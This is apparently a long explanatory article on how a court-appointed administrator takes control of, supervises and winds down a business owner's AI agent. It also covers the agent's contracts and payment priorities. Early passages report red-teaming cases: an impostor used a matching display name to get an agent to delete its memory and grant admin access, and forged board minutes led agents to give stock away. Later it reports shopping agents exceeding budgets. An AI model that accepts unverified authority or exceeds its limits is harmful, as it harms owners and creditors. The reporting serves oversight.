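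An administrator who simply starts chatting with the agent may be unable to override its standing instructions, because they rank above a user's messages. Suppose Dana's standing instructions require her personal approval for any refund over $100. If the administrator approves one as a user, Dana's instruction still ranks higher, and the agent may wait indefinitely for her approval even though she has died. The administrator therefore has to replace the standing instructions. A later instruction overrides a contradictory earlier one at the same level, but deleting the old text is safer than relying on the model to detect the conflict.

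In October 2025, however, OpenAI clarified that models may sometimes treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority, if this fits the user's intentions and avoids unintended side effects. That might let an agent follow setup instructions in a file its user asked it to work with, but it would be a poor basis for handing over a business in response to an emailed court order. OpenAI's notes on its December 2025 and August 2026 updates mention no change to the ranking.

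These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and both acknowledge that the models do not always do so. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Natalie Shapira and colleagues had twenty AI researchers spend two weeks trying to interfere with OpenClaw agents that had email, chat accounts, lasting memory and the ability to run commands. One researcher changed their display name on the chat service Discord to match the owner's. In a channel where the agent had already identified the owner, it detected that the underlying user number was different. In a new private channel, it accepted the name, deleted its memory files when asked and gave the impostor administrative access. The paper reports eleven case studies rather than a success rate, so it shows that such takeovers can happen but not how often.

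An experiment at *The Wall Street Journal* came closer to a forged appointment. In late 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let an AI agent run a vending machine in the newsroom, with a second agent as its chief executive. Joanna Stern reported that a colleague posted a fake document declaring the business a public-benefit corporation, and fake board minutes suspending the chief executive's power to approve decisions. The agents eventually accepted the documents and made everything free. The machine started with $1,000 and ended more than $1,000 in the red.

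Newer models may be harder to fool, but in both experiments a stranger could write to the agent where it expected to hear from people with authority, and the agent had no dependable way to check who was writing. A real administrator who sends a message claiming a court appointment gives the agent the same kind of evidence, so an agent that accepts it will probably accept a fraudster's message too.

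The administrator should therefore prove the appointment to the host and the developer, obtain the operator account from them, and use it to change the agent's standing instructions. The new instructions should name the accounts that can now direct the agent, exclude Dana's, and cancel any rule that depends on her approval. They can also mention the court and the case number, since an explanation may help the model interpret unusual requests, but their authority comes from their place in the standing instructions. The administrator can then test the change by sending a harmless instruction from an unapproved account. If the agent obeys, the administrator should keep it disconnected from money and customers.

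Under this arrangement, the host, rather than the agent, must verify the receiver's authority. A thief who persuades the host to hand over the operator account would look as legitimate to the agent as a receiver would. The arrangement is still an improvement, because a host can telephone the court to check.

### When control fails

An uncooperative contractor may be the most ordinary obstacle. Spirit, a trucking insurer, relied on outside companies for much of its work. According to Spirit Commercial Auto Risk Retention Group (2019), a Nevada court put it into temporary receivership on 18 January 2019 and made the receivership permanent on 27 February. Law360's *Execs Sandbagged Failed Trucking Insurer Receiver, Jury Told* reports the receiver's allegation at trial that executives of one outside company created "extraordinary" roadblocks in the days after the takeover, when the receiver was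 trying to tell customers that the insurer was finished.

Suing a contractor can take years. Spirit's receiver claimed money from several companies, but the trial court sent the claims against two groups of contractors to arbitration and paused the rest. The receiver argued that her appointment did not authorise her to start an arbitration. In *Order Denying Petition* (2022), the Supreme Court of Nevada refused to intervene, noting that the appointment order expressly did not limit her to the powers it listed. By then, three years had passed since the takeover.

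If a technician ran Dana's agent under a service contract, the administrator might face the same delay. Missed deadlines, incomplete password lists and demands for payment before handover are early signs of this. The administrator should go to the host and the developer at once rather than wait for the technician. But if the accounts are in the technician's name, those companies may refuse to act unless the order covers accounts that other people hold for Dana.

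A forged order could put the wrong person in charge of an agent. In 2021 Apple and Meta gave customer data to hackers who posed as police officers and sent fake emergency requests, according to Bloomberg. Those requests did not need a judge's signature, whereas a host can check a court order against the court's records. The host should call the clerk on the number listed on the court's website, not the one in the letter. Pressure to skip this check is a warning sign, as is a request to send money to a new account. The clerk may be unable to confirm much about a sealed case, so the judge should authorise the clerk to confirm the administrator's name and powers.

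Some agents have no host that can hand over control. A program on a public blockchain runs on many computers at once, and its creators can make it impossible to change. Tornado Cash, a service that hides the trail of cryptocurrency payments, used programs of this kind. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a US appeals court held that they were not property under the sanctions law because nobody could own or control them. The ruling concerned sanctions, but its reasoning would be a problem for an administrator whose authority depends on the agent being property.

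Most agents that use blockchains depend on companies that a court can order to stop serving them. The language model normally runs on ordinary servers, and the agent may need an exchange to turn its tokens into dollars. Cutting off these services would not give the administrator control of the agent, however, and the administrator might never recover the money in its wallet.

Sealed hardware can also be an obstacle, because some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. A host can still switch the machine off, but if the only key to the agent's wallet is inside, the money could be lost permanently. The administrator should find out whether a backup exists before asking the host to cut the power. If there is no backup, the judge has to weigh the money in the wallet against the harm the agent could do while it keeps running. If the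 program already names a successor, the judge may not have to make that choice.

If payments continue from a wallet after the administrator has cancelled every known credential, either someone has missed a copy or the agent is beyond the order's reach. The administrator should promptly tell the judge and ask for narrower duties, such as warning suppliers and freezing any money that reaches an exchange. Otherwise customers may assume that the administrator is supervising the agent when no one can direct it.

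## The administrator's duties in running, pausing or stopping the agent

Once the administrator controls the agent's accounts, they have to decide what the agent should do next. Two administrators could read the same logs and lawfully give opposite instructions if they serve different people. No known statute or court decision deals specifically with this choice, so the answers for Dana's agent have to come from analogy.

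### Whom the administrator serves

A receiver answers only to the court, as Ormond (2026) stresses in *The Receivers Oath of Neutrality*. The lender or shareholder who asked for the appointment is not the receiver's client. But under a California court rule reproduced by the law firm Jeffer Mangels, the receiver acts for the benefit of everyone who may have an interest in the property. According to ECJ's *What Duties Do Receivers Have To Creditors?*, that includes creditors who are not parties to the case, so Dana's suppliers could expect answers to reasonable questions.

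A conservator owes the incapacitated adult loyalty and prudence under Maine Revised Statutes' *Duties of conservator*. Maine Revised Statutes' *General duties; relation and liability to persons interested in estate* requires a personal representative to work for the heirs, subject to creditors' rights, and to settle the estate as quickly and efficiently as the estate's best interests allow. U.S. Code's *Duties of trustee* requires a bankruptcy trustee in a liquidation to turn the estate's property into money and close the case promptly.

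| Administrator | Serves | Likely instructions to Dana's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver | The court, and everyone with a claim on the property | Ship paid orders if the judge agrees, favour no supplier, buy nothing new |
| Conservator | Dana | Keep the business going much as she ran it, within what she can afford |
| Personal representative | Heirs and creditors | Finish current work, sell down the stock, prepare the business for an heir or buyer |
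| Bankruptcy trustee | The bankruptcy estate, mainly for creditors | Stop trading, list the stock and debts, hold the prepaid orders until the trustee has decided how to treat them |

The administrators' duties differ most clearly over new sales. A conservator may have good reason to let the agent keep selling for months, since Dana might recover and want her business back. A trustee in a liquidation needs the court's permission to run the business at all. A personal representative falls in between. Minnesota Statutes' *Transactions authorized for personal representatives; exceptions* (2025) lets the representative continue an unincorporated business for up to four months if that is a reasonable way to preserve its value, including goodwill. Dana's agent could take about 18,000 outward actions in that time. Continuing for longer generally requires a court order, or turning the business into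 a company with no objection from the heirs.

English receivers may have less freedom. The Insolvency Service manual *Court Appointed Receiver* limits a receiver's basic duty to collecting the property and paying the money into court or as the court directs. Unless the judge also appointed the receiver as manager, the receiver could probably use the agent to collect unpaid invoices but not to sell more bicycle parts.

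### What every administrator has to do

The duty of loyalty bars the administrator from using the agent for private gain. An administrator who owns a parts shop should not let Dana's agent buy from it without the court's approval, even at a fair price. Kolt (2026) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that people may not know about conflicts of interest affecting their agents, and that an agent could use confidential information for marketing or to train new models. The administrator should therefore check whether the developer or any other supplier is using Dana's customer messages for either purpose.

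In Maine, a conservator's duty of care includes making a reasonable effort to verify facts that matter to managing the property. A conservator whom the court chose for special expertise must also use that expertise. A software engineer who wins the appointment by promising to understand the agent therefore could not later plead ignorance of its settings.

The duty to preserve value has limits. ABI's *§ 704*, a digest of bankruptcy rulings, includes a case in which looters stripped a debtor's building and the court found that the trustee had not breached his duty by failing to secure it. An administrator likewise need not keep every part of Dana's business alive whatever the cost. The Minnesota statute lets a personal representative abandon property that is worthless to the estate. But unlike an abandoned van, an abandoned agent with working credentials can go on buying, so the administrator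 should cancel the credentials before abandoning it. *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986) is a rough precedent. In that case, the US Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy trustee could not abandon contaminated property in breach of state laws protecting the public from identified hazards.

Accounting is one duty that an agent can make easier. In an old Illinois case from the Caselaw Access Project, a receiver defended his spending as a matter for his own judgment. The court replied that his discretion was very limited, and that he should have asked permission first and kept itemized accounts. Dana's agent may already record every payment to the second. The administrator still has to check those records against the bank's, because an agent's log can be incomplete or wrong.

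Under Washington State law, a conservator has 30 days to notify the court of any substantial change in the value of the property. An agent with full access to Dana's account could cause such a change in minutes, so the administrator needs an automatic alert rather than a monthly review.

An administrator also has to obey the law, even when breaking it would make more money for creditors or heirs. Section 959(b) of title 28 of the US Code requires trustees, receivers and managers in federal cases to operate property according to valid state law, just as its owner would have to (FindLaw, *Trustees and receivers suable; management; State laws*). Administrators appointed by state courts have no general exemption either. California, for example, prohibits using a bot to mislead people there about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. If Dana had told the agent to sign its sales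 messages "Dana" and deny being software, the administrator would need to remove that instruction before letting the agent contact Californian customers again.

### What Dana would choose and what would be best for her

A conservator can do what the person would have chosen, a standard often called substituted judgment, or what serves the person best. The two standards usually lead to the same decision, but not when the person enjoyed taking risks.

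Suppose Dana loves speculating on discontinued racing parts and has told the agent to keep buying them in batches of $10,000. Each batch has a 30% chance of selling for $40,000 and is otherwise worthless. A batch returns $12,000 on average, a gain of $2,000, but seven times out of ten Dana loses the full $10,000. She then has a stroke, and the agent is about to buy the next batch.

Substituted judgment favours the purchase, because the conservator has to consider Dana's known directions, preferences, opinions, values and actions, and all of them support it. Cancelling it is probably in her best interests, though, because the business has only $14,200 to spare. One failed batch would leave $4,200, and a second would leave the business $5,800 short.

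Under Maine law, the conservator follows Dana's own choice unless it is unknown, would fail to preserve the resources she needs for her well-being and lifestyle, or would otherwise unreasonably harm her. Whether to buy another batch therefore depends on what else she owns. If she has $500,000 in savings, the conservator could reasonably buy it. If the business is her only income and she now has medical bills, the conservator should refuse.

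The case for substituted judgment is that adults may take risks with their own money, and losing capacity should not subject them to someone else's more cautious choices. The main objection is that the conservator has to guess. Dana loved the strategy while she could watch the agent and stop it after a bad month, but she might not want it if she knew she could no longer do either. The statutory test is what she would decide "if able", but it is unclear whether this imaginary Dana knows about the stroke. The better reading is that she does, because the conservator is deciding for her present circumstances.

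An agent's records can be unusually good evidence of what its principal wanted, since they may contain years of instructions. But they can also mislead, because a standing instruction may be out of date and the agent may have written some of its saved notes itself. The conservator should look for messages Dana typed, and give more weight to what she did after losses than to her general enthusiasm. If she can still express a view, the conservator must encourage her to take part in the decision as far as feasible.

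England and Wales use best interests as the overall test, but the decision-maker has to consider the person's past and present wishes. An English deputy would start from the person's best interests rather than their wishes, but might often reach the same result.

Other administrators have less freedom to follow Dana's preferences. If she died, her heirs would receive the profit from a successful batch, but a failed batch could leave too little to pay her creditors. Her personal representative should therefore cancel the strategy unless her will says otherwise. A receiver or bankruptcy trustee should also cancel it, because neither is appointed to speculate with creditors' money.

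### Choosing whether to pause, run or shut down

The administrator has three main options: pause all of the agent's activity, let it do a short list of tasks under supervision, or shut it down and keep its records. The sequence below makes an early mistake less likely to cause serious losses.

1. Pause the agent on taking control. Exempt a task only if stopping it could injure someone or ruin goods, and find a person to take it over if possible.
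2. Read the logs and test the controls. If the administrator cannot see what the agent does or limit it, shut it down.
3. List the tasks that the beneficiaries need, and compare the agent with a person doing each one by hand. If the agent is not worth its cost or its risks, shut it down.
4. Let it perform the remaining tasks, if the appointment and the law allow them, with approvals, spending caps and a date for reviewing the arrangement.

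The administrator pauses the agent first because they know least at the beginning and can easily reverse a pause. A pause becomes the wrong choice when it continues without producing new information. Rising refund requests, a falling marketplace rating and unanswered messages are signs that it has gone on too long. If all 40 of Dana's customers demanded their money back, the business would have to return $12,000, most of what it can spare, although it would keep the parts.

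Limiting the agent to a short list of tasks makes sense when those tasks matter to the estate and are easy to check. For Dana's agent, the list could be booking the 40 shipments, sending tracking numbers and answering questions about existing orders. Running the agent costs almost nothing extra while the prepaid computing lasts. If it needed another month just to ship those orders, computing would cost $22.50 per order, and a temporary worker could probably do the work for less. The administrator should therefore schedule the review for a few days before the prepaid period ends.

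It makes sense for the administrator to require approval only for payments, refunds, price changes and new promises, and to check a sample of everything else. If 15 of 150 daily actions needed approval, at two minutes each, approving them would take half an hour a day, compared with five hours for all 150. With the $1,700 balance and $50 payment limit suggested for the handover, the agent could still spend everything in 34 payments, so it also needs a daily spending limit.

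The clearest sign that supervised running has failed is an action by the agent that was not on the list. Other signs are payments that cluster just below the cap and an administrator who has started approving requests without reading them. In any of these cases, the administrator should pause the agent again and find the cause, even if the result was profitable.

Shutting the agent down is best when its work is finished, a person can do the work more cheaply, or nobody can control the agent. A bankruptcy trustee often reaches this point within days, while a conservator may never reach it. The administrator should update the saved copy of the agent's records and check that somebody can open it before letting the host delete the server. Shutdown was probably premature if staff can no longer find customers' orders, a buyer would have paid more for a working business, or Dana's doctors expect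 her home next month. Good records make it possible to restart the agent, though perhaps on a different model.

### How much the administrator can leave to the agent

Administrators routinely delegate work. The Minnesota statute lets a personal representative employ "persons", including agents, to perform any act of administration, "whether or not discretionary", and rely on their recommendations without investigating independently. This provision probably does not let the representative leave Dana's whole business to her AI agent, because it covers persons, not software, and its examples are attorneys, auditors and investment advisers.

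Bankruptcy trustees have more specific limits on delegation. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Handbook for Chapter 7 Trustees* (2012), a trustee can delegate many duties but remains accountable for all of them. The trustee must do some tasks personally, such as reviewing and signing all cheques, checking bank statements within ten days of receipt, and controlling passwords and access rights in the case management system. An AI agent could prepare a payment for the trustee to review, but letting the agent send it without review would defeat the purpose of these controls.

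The administrator also has practical reasons for caution. Kolt says it can be difficult to tell, even afterwards, whether an agent has met its goals effectively and ethically. Instructions always leave gaps. His example is an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform, but not which transactions it may enter or how it may market the products. An agent that is uncertain about its principal's goals is more likely to ask for clarification. If the agent creates subagents, the administrator has to supervise those too. Under ordinary agency law, a human agent generally needs the principal's consent to appoint a subagent, except in emergencies. An administrator could adopt the same rule by turning off the agent's ability to create subagents.

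Bloomberg Law's article on OpenClaw compares such agents to trustees because they act continuously and use their own judgment. It adds that the comparison is weak because the agent's "fiduciary duty" is ultimately a system prompt (its standing instructions), which no court can enforce against the software. If the agent pays one creditor ahead of another, a judge can question and penalise only the administrator.

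A sensible rule is for the administrator to reserve decisions that require choosing between people to whom they owe duties. The agent can pick the cheapest courier or draft a reply about a late parcel, since mistakes are small and easy to find. It can also recommend a price or a refund. The administrator should personally decide which creditor to pay, whether to settle a claim or sell the business, and what to report to the court.

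An administrator can also supervise too closely. If Dana's agent has set prices successfully for three years, an administrator who knows nothing about bicycles may do worse by overriding it every day. Close supervision also uses up the time that delegation should save. For routine decisions that the agent has handled well, it may be more prudent to set a range and let the agent work within it.

### Personal liability and when to ask the court

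An administrator can be personally liable without profiting. In 1935 a federal court appointed Darrow trustee of two trusts that held the securities of 27 property companies. According to FindLaw's text of *Mosser v. Darrow* (1951), he hired the trusts' two promoters because he thought they were indispensable, and agreed that they could keep trading in the companies' securities for their own profit. They sometimes bought bonds and sold them to Darrow at a profit the same day. In one deal he paid $12,447 for securities that had cost them about $8,000. Darrow kept none of the profit and argued that his buying programme had benefited the trusts overall. The Supreme Court still held him liable for $43,447.46, because a trustee cannot authorise others to do what he is forbidden to do himself.

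Justice Black dissented. He thought it grossly unfair to apply a new rule to an honest mistake, though he saw merit in the rule for future cases.

The majority distinguished Darrow from a trustee deceived by apparently trustworthy staff, for whom negligence might be the test. An administrator who found that an AI agent had been instructed to give Dana's friends secret discounts, and left the instruction in place because the agent was too useful to disturb, would seem to be repeating Darrow's mistake. An administrator who tested the agent properly but missed a hidden fault would have a much better defence.

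Protection from liability for ordinary mistakes varies. *A Chapter 7 Trustee's Qualified Right of Immunity May Be No Shield* (Arabov, 2018) describes a three-way split among US appeals courts over trustees' immunity for negligent, grossly negligent and intentional conduct. vLex's *What Is a Receiver?*, a Colorado practice text, says of receivers' immunity as officers of the court, "Do not plan on it." An Arizona statute quoted by the probate lawyer Richard Keyt makes a personal representative who misuses a power liable to the same extent as a trustee.

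Some rules are more forgiving. A Maine court must judge a conservator's management by the circumstances at the time and "not by hindsight", and cannot charge a personal representative for conduct that was authorised when it happened. According to the comment on *Mass. General Laws c.190B § 3-703*, a representative may rely on an appointment even if later proceedings change who inherits. This would help an administrator if a new will turned up after the agent had sold the stock, but would not excuse a failure to supervise the sales.

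Under the Barton doctrine, anyone who wants to sue a receiver usually needs permission from the appointing court. Federal law makes an exception for claims about "carrying on business" with the property. According to ECJ's *The exception to the Barton doctrine contained in 28 U.S.C. 959(a)*, nearly all courts have limited the exception to federal appointees. The American Bankruptcy Institute reports that one appellate panel read it more narrowly than its wording suggests, in a case about a consultant who allegedly overcharged the business he was managing. Because of the exception, a federal receiver who keeps an agent trading risks more lawsuits than one who switches it off, which may encourage receivers to stop agents that customers still need. A judge can reduce that incentive by approving a specific list of tasks in advance.

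For protection, *Mosser* recommends asking the court for instructions, with notice to those affected, and filing accounts promptly. In eight years, Darrow had filed one account for one trust and none for the other. If he had disclosed the arrangement and obtained approval, creditors who agreed to it might have lost the right to object later. An administrator should ask the court for instructions before continuing a risky strategy, keeping an agent whose methods may be unlawful, or erasing records that someone might need, and also when heirs and creditors disagree. The administrator can make routine decisions alone. In an estate as small as Dana's, the administrator should combine the difficult questions in one application.

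Insurance can cover part of the remaining risk. The Minnesota statute lets a personal representative insure the estate and themselves against claims by outsiders. The administrator should ask the insurer in writing whether the policy covers an AI agent's actions, because a policy for a bicycle shop may exclude them or be unclear.

### Whether the administrator owes the agent anything

Since the agent is property under present law, the administrator owes it no duties. An administrator who spent Dana's money on the agent's supposed welfare would be taking that money from someone with a legal claim to it. Shutting down her agent also leaves the underlying model available to everyone else who uses it.

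Some philosophers and AI researchers think that AI systems may come to have interests of their own, and that people should take simple precautions before the question is settled. On that view, the administrator should at least avoid erasing the agent's memory without a reason. An administrator who thinks the agent has no interests would do nearly the same during the appointment, because they have to preserve the memory files as evidence anyway. The two views would lead to different decisions if somebody proposed to keep the agent running for its own sake, which no administrator could justify to the principal's creditors without a change in the law.

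## What becomes of the agent's earlier commitments

By the time an administrator takes over Dana's business, her agent has promised parts to 40 customers and agreed to buy $45,000 of goods from suppliers. Its message history may also contain hundreds of smaller promises, such as to hold a price or offer a free exchange. The administrator must find out which promises bind the business before deciding which to keep. This is harder than usual because the agent may have made some of the promises after Dana died.

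### Contracts that no person approved

In the US, section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, lets two electronic agents form a contract with each other. Under Minnesota's version, *Automated Transactions*, they can do so "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. If Dana's agent placed an order with a supplier's system at 3 a.m., the order can bind both businesses, and ordinary sales law determines its terms. Australia's Electronic Transactions Act has a similar rule, according to Blycha and colleagues.

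These rules leave open whom the contract binds. The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025) addresses this question. The United Nations commission on trade law adopted it in 2024, but it has no legal force until a country enacts it. Under the model law, the parties can agree in advance how to attribute a system's actions. Otherwise an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. The accompanying guide lists factors for identifying this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. While Dana is well, all of these point to her. After her death, she is still the person who deployed the agent, but nobody controls it and her estate receives the goods. A judge applying this test would probably choose the estate, since the host has no interest in bicycle parts and the only other option is to attribute the contract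 to nobody.

*Artificial acceptance*, an analysis by the UK law firm Cripps, treats an AI agent as an instrument through which its user acts. The terms the agent accepts bind the user, even if the user never saw them, provided the seller took reasonable steps to disclose them. According to Hacker and Holweg's *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (2026), EU law allows electronic contracts but has no general rule for attributing an autonomous system's actions. The paper proposes attributing them to the principal that deploys the system, unless the other side acts in bad faith or the agent has obviously exceeded its authority.

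### Orders beyond the agent's authority

Shopping agents sometimes exceed their limits. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* describes a study in which agents buying a mobile phone went substantially over the user's maximum budget about 10% of the time, and nearly 20% of the time when the user set a mid-range budget. So an administrator should expect to find some purchases that Dana never authorised.

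When a human agent exceeds instructions, the principal may still have to honour the deal. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, the principal is bound if the other side reasonably believed, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent could make the deal. Software cannot legally be an agent (Kleinberger 2011), so the doctrine applies to AI agents by analogy at most. According to Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won't Be Testifying*, US courts have not yet decided whether a company is bound by what its AI agent does outside its set limits.

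Suppose Dana had capped orders at $5,000, and the agent ordered $7,000 of wheels from a supplier it had used for years. The supplier could not see the cap, so the administrator should assume that the order binds the business. That may change if the order is obviously wrong. Under an optional article in the UNCITRAL model law, the other side cannot rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Gilbert + Tobin reproduce a social media post in which a car dealer's chatbot agrees to sell a Chevy Tahoe for $1 and calls the offer legally binding. A buyer could hardly rely on that offer under the article. A supplier that received an order for 2,000 saddles from a shop that normally buys 20 would be in a similar position, and should call the shop to check.

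Regular trading partners can deal with the problem in advance by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft that the European Law Institute has not adopted, offers several definitions of an "unexpected outcome". If Dana and her supplier had chosen the definition based on the user's own settings, the $7,000 order would count as unexpected because it broke her cap, but it probably would not under the definition based on reasonable expectations.

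Hacker and Holweg propose a "traffic light" system, in which each agent would carry a standard grade of authority that people and other software could check. A supplier's system could then have refused the $7,000 order automatically. An administrator could also use the signal to tell every trading partner at once that the agent no longer had authority to buy. Hacker and Holweg also propose that legislators list acts that no agent may perform alone, such as selling a business's core assets.

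An administrator can accidentally make an unauthorised purchase binding. If they know the facts and keep the benefits, a court may find that they ratified the purchase, meaning they approved it afterwards. Any goods delivered should therefore stay in their boxes until the administrator has decided whether to dispute the order. The UNCITRAL model law also leaves intact any claim the estate may have against the company that supplied a faulty system.

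### Deals made after the principal died or lost capacity

What happens to orders the agent placed after Dana died may depend on when people learned of her death. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of US law that courts often follow, sets out the rules for human agents. Under section 3.07, a principal's death ends the agent's actual authority, but only once the agent has notice of it. The termination also takes effect against a third party once that party has notice. Under section 3.11, an agent who has lost actual authority may keep apparent authority for as long as the other side can reasonably believe the agent still has actual authority.

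Suppose Dana dies on Monday, and on Wednesday her agent orders $3,000 of tyres from each of two suppliers. One supplier read her obituary on Tuesday, and the other doesn't know she has died. By analogy with section 3.07, the estate could refuse the order from the supplier that knew, but would probably have to honour the other.

State laws vary. Montana Code Annotated's *Circumstances that terminate agency not coupled with interest* (2023) ends most agencies on death or incapacity as to "every person having notice". Arizona Revised Statutes' *Revocation; termination; effect; notice* protects someone who acts under a durable power of attorney in good faith and without actual knowledge of the principal's death, and their acts bind the principal's successors. The previous version of the Restatement was harsher on third parties because it generally ended the agent's authority at death even without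 notice, subject to some exceptions, as *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?* recounts. Under that rule, neither tyre supplier would normally have a contract.

It is unclear what would count as notice to software. Dana's agent doesn't know things as an employee does, but its inbox may contain a message of condolence. If a court treated that message as notice, the estate's liability could depend on how the agent sorts its email. Notice to the supplier is easier to prove, so the administrator should write to every trading partner on the first day, giving the date of death and explaining that the agent can no longer place orders.

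An administrator who knows that the agent is still placing orders and tells nobody could be liable for those orders. Under section 2.05 of the Restatement, a person can be liable for a deal they never authorised if they know that someone believes it is on their account, know that the belief might lead others to act, and do not take reasonable steps to correct it. The other side must have justifiably relied on the belief.

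The result is different if the agent is only Dana's tool. A dead person cannot make a contract, and at common law an offer normally lapses when the person who made it dies. On that view, the agent's Wednesday orders came from nobody, and neither supplier has a contract. A supplier that had already delivered could claim the tyres back, or their value if the estate had used them, but not its lost profit.

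The notice rule seems fairer, because Dana's family will usually learn of her death before a distant supplier does. The main objection is that her heirs and creditors would have to pay for orders that no living person wanted. A legislature could reduce that burden by protecting suppliers only on orders of the business's usual size.

Incapacity gives suppliers more protection. Under section 3.08, the agent's authority ends only when the agent has notice that the loss of capacity is permanent or that a court has found the principal incapable. The same test applies to a third party. In variant B, few people will know either soon after the stroke. Dana's agent could take 2,100 outward actions in the first two weeks, and any orders among them would probably bind her, even if the supplier knew she was in hospital. A conservator should therefore tell suppliers that the agent has lost its authority,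 rather than rely on news of the stroke.

If a company is the principal, Dana's death does not end the agent's authority, because the company still exists. The authority generally ends when the company ceases to exist or begins a process that will end its existence. Under Section 3.07, this does not depend on notice, although suppliers may still be able to rely on apparent authority.

### Performing, renegotiating, assigning and rejecting

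Most contracts remain binding after a party dies, so Dana's estate has to perform hers or pay damages. The main exception is for personal services. If she had promised to build a pair of wheels by hand, her death would end that duty, though the estate would have to return any deposit. The exception will rarely apply to work the agent did, since a customer who bought a chain from an automated shop was not relying on Dana's skill. The Uniform Probate Code lets a personal representative perform, compromise or refuse to perform contracts that continue as obligations of the estate, but a solvent estate that refuses still owes full damages. The same is true in a conservatorship, where Dana remains a party to her contracts and the damages come out of her property.

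A bankruptcy trustee has more discretion. The U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 365* lets the trustee assume or reject an executory contract, one under which both sides still have substantial duties to perform, if the court approves. To assume a contract that the business has broken, the trustee must fix the breach and compensate the other side, or give adequate assurance of promptly doing both. The trustee must also show that the business can perform in future.

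Dana's supplier orders are executory because the suppliers have not delivered and the company has not paid. The trustee cannot assume her 40 prepaid orders under section 365, because the customers have paid and owe nothing more, so those orders are not executory. The customers have claims for money instead, although the judge could permit shipping if that were better for the estate.

A trustee who assumes a contract can usually assign it to a buyer, even if the contract forbids assignment, if there is adequate assurance that the buyer will perform. The bankruptcy estate is then not liable for later breaches. Outside bankruptcy, Dana or her estate would normally remain liable if the buyer defaulted, unless the supplier agreed to release them.

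The trustee cannot assume an agreement to lend money, and so cannot keep borrowing on the company's credit line. The trustee also cannot assign a contract without the other side's consent if law outside bankruptcy allows that side to refuse to deal with a new party. Courts have often applied this rule to non-exclusive software licences, so a buyer of Dana's agent might need the developer's consent or a new account with the developer. In most other contracts, a clause that ends the agreement because of the bankruptcy is unenforceable, so the host generally could not rely on one to shut down the server.

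In a Chapter 7 liquidation, the trustee has 60 days after the order for relief to assume most contracts of this kind, unless the judge extends the deadline within those 60 days. The law treats any contract not assumed by then as rejected. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Civil Resource Manual* warns that this happens on day 61 even if the trustee has asked the court to decide and it has not yet ruled. In a Chapter 11 reorganisation, the trustee can wait until the court confirms a plan, but the other side can ask the judge to set an earlier date, as a supplier holding $45,000 of bicycle parts for Dana would have good reason to do.

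Rejecting a contract in bankruptcy does not cancel it. Tempnology, a clothing maker, had licensed its trademark to Mission Product, then went into bankruptcy and rejected the agreement. Lower courts had struggled with whether rejection rescinds a contract, according to SCOTUSblog. In *Mission Product Holdings, Inc. v. Tempnology, LLC* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Mission could go on using the trademark. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Licensee May Continue Using a Trademark after Rejection, Supreme Court Rules* quotes Justice Kagan: "A rejection breaches a contract but does not rescind it."

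Suppose Dana's agent had given another shop a two-year license to use her product photographs for a monthly fee. The trustee could stop supplying new photographs, but rejecting the license would not entitle the trustee to make the shop take down the old ones. The shop could claim damages for any money it lost because the new ones stopped. The law treats the breach as occurring just before the bankruptcy filing, so the shop would be paid alongside other unsecured creditors, who often receive only a small fraction of what they are owed.

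Receivers have traditionally had even more freedom. Before the uniform act on commercial real estate receiverships, the owner's contracts did not bind a receiver, according to King & Spalding's *Seeking Clarity Through the Uniform Commercial Real Estate Receivership Act*. Nevada Revised Statutes' *Executory contract* (2019) and Utah Code's *Executory contract* (2025) let a receiver adopt or reject a contract with the court's approval. In Nevada, a receiver who does not ask for that approval within a reasonable time is treated as having rejected the contract, and the other party can claim against the receivership. Performing the contract in the meantime does not count as adopting it, so a receiver could accept a few deliveries while deciding. Because the act concerns real estate, a receiver for a bicycle business may need the judge to put similar powers in the order.

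Under Maryland Code's *Executory contract* (2019), part of a broader act on commercial receiverships, a receiver has until the court approves the final report to decide whether to assume or reject a contract. The other party must first have notice of the contract and an opportunity for a hearing. Without those steps, the law treats the contract as rejected.

Any of these administrators can try to renegotiate first. A supplier may agree to deliver half the goods, take back unsold stock or wait for payment. Whether it agrees will depend partly on what it would receive if the administrator refused the contract.

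### The order of payment

The order of payment largely decides who bears the loss when there isn't enough money for everyone, and otherwise affects only how long people wait. The table shows the main ranks in a company's Chapter 7 liquidation, from first to last.

| Claim | Example from Dana's business |
|---|---|
| Secured loans, up to the value of the collateral | A bank with security over the stock |
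| Costs of the bankruptcy | The trustee's fees, computing after the filing, and goods that arrived in the 20 days before it |
| Ordinary business debts from the gap after creditors file | Orders the agent placed before the court granted relief or appointed a trustee |
| Recent wages, up to a limit | None, as Dana has no staff |
| Consumers' deposits, up to $3,800 each | The 40 prepaid orders, if the customers bought for personal use |
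| Certain taxes | Unpaid sales tax |
| Other unsecured debts | Older supplier invoices, and damages for rejected contracts |

Debts that the agent incurs with the trustee's authority generally rank as costs of the bankruptcy, ahead of most of the company's existing debts. If the agent accepts a $5,000 delivery after the filing, that supplier may collect the full price while earlier creditors receive only a fraction of what they are owed. The trustee should therefore turn deliveries away until deciding whether to assume the contract. The trustee should also check what the agent paid in the 90 days before the filing, because the estate can sometimes recover payments that favoured one creditor over others.

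Under the Uniform Probate Code, an estate pays claims in a different order. Administration costs come first, followed by funeral expenses, debts with priority under federal law, medical bills from the last illness and debts with priority under state law. Customers and suppliers normally share what remains in proportion to what the estate owes them, and an invoice already due does not outrank one due next month. An agent that keeps paying invoices as they fall due could therefore give some creditors more than their share of an insolvent estate. The representative should suspend automatic payments until they know Dana's estate can pay everyone.

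### Promises without legal force

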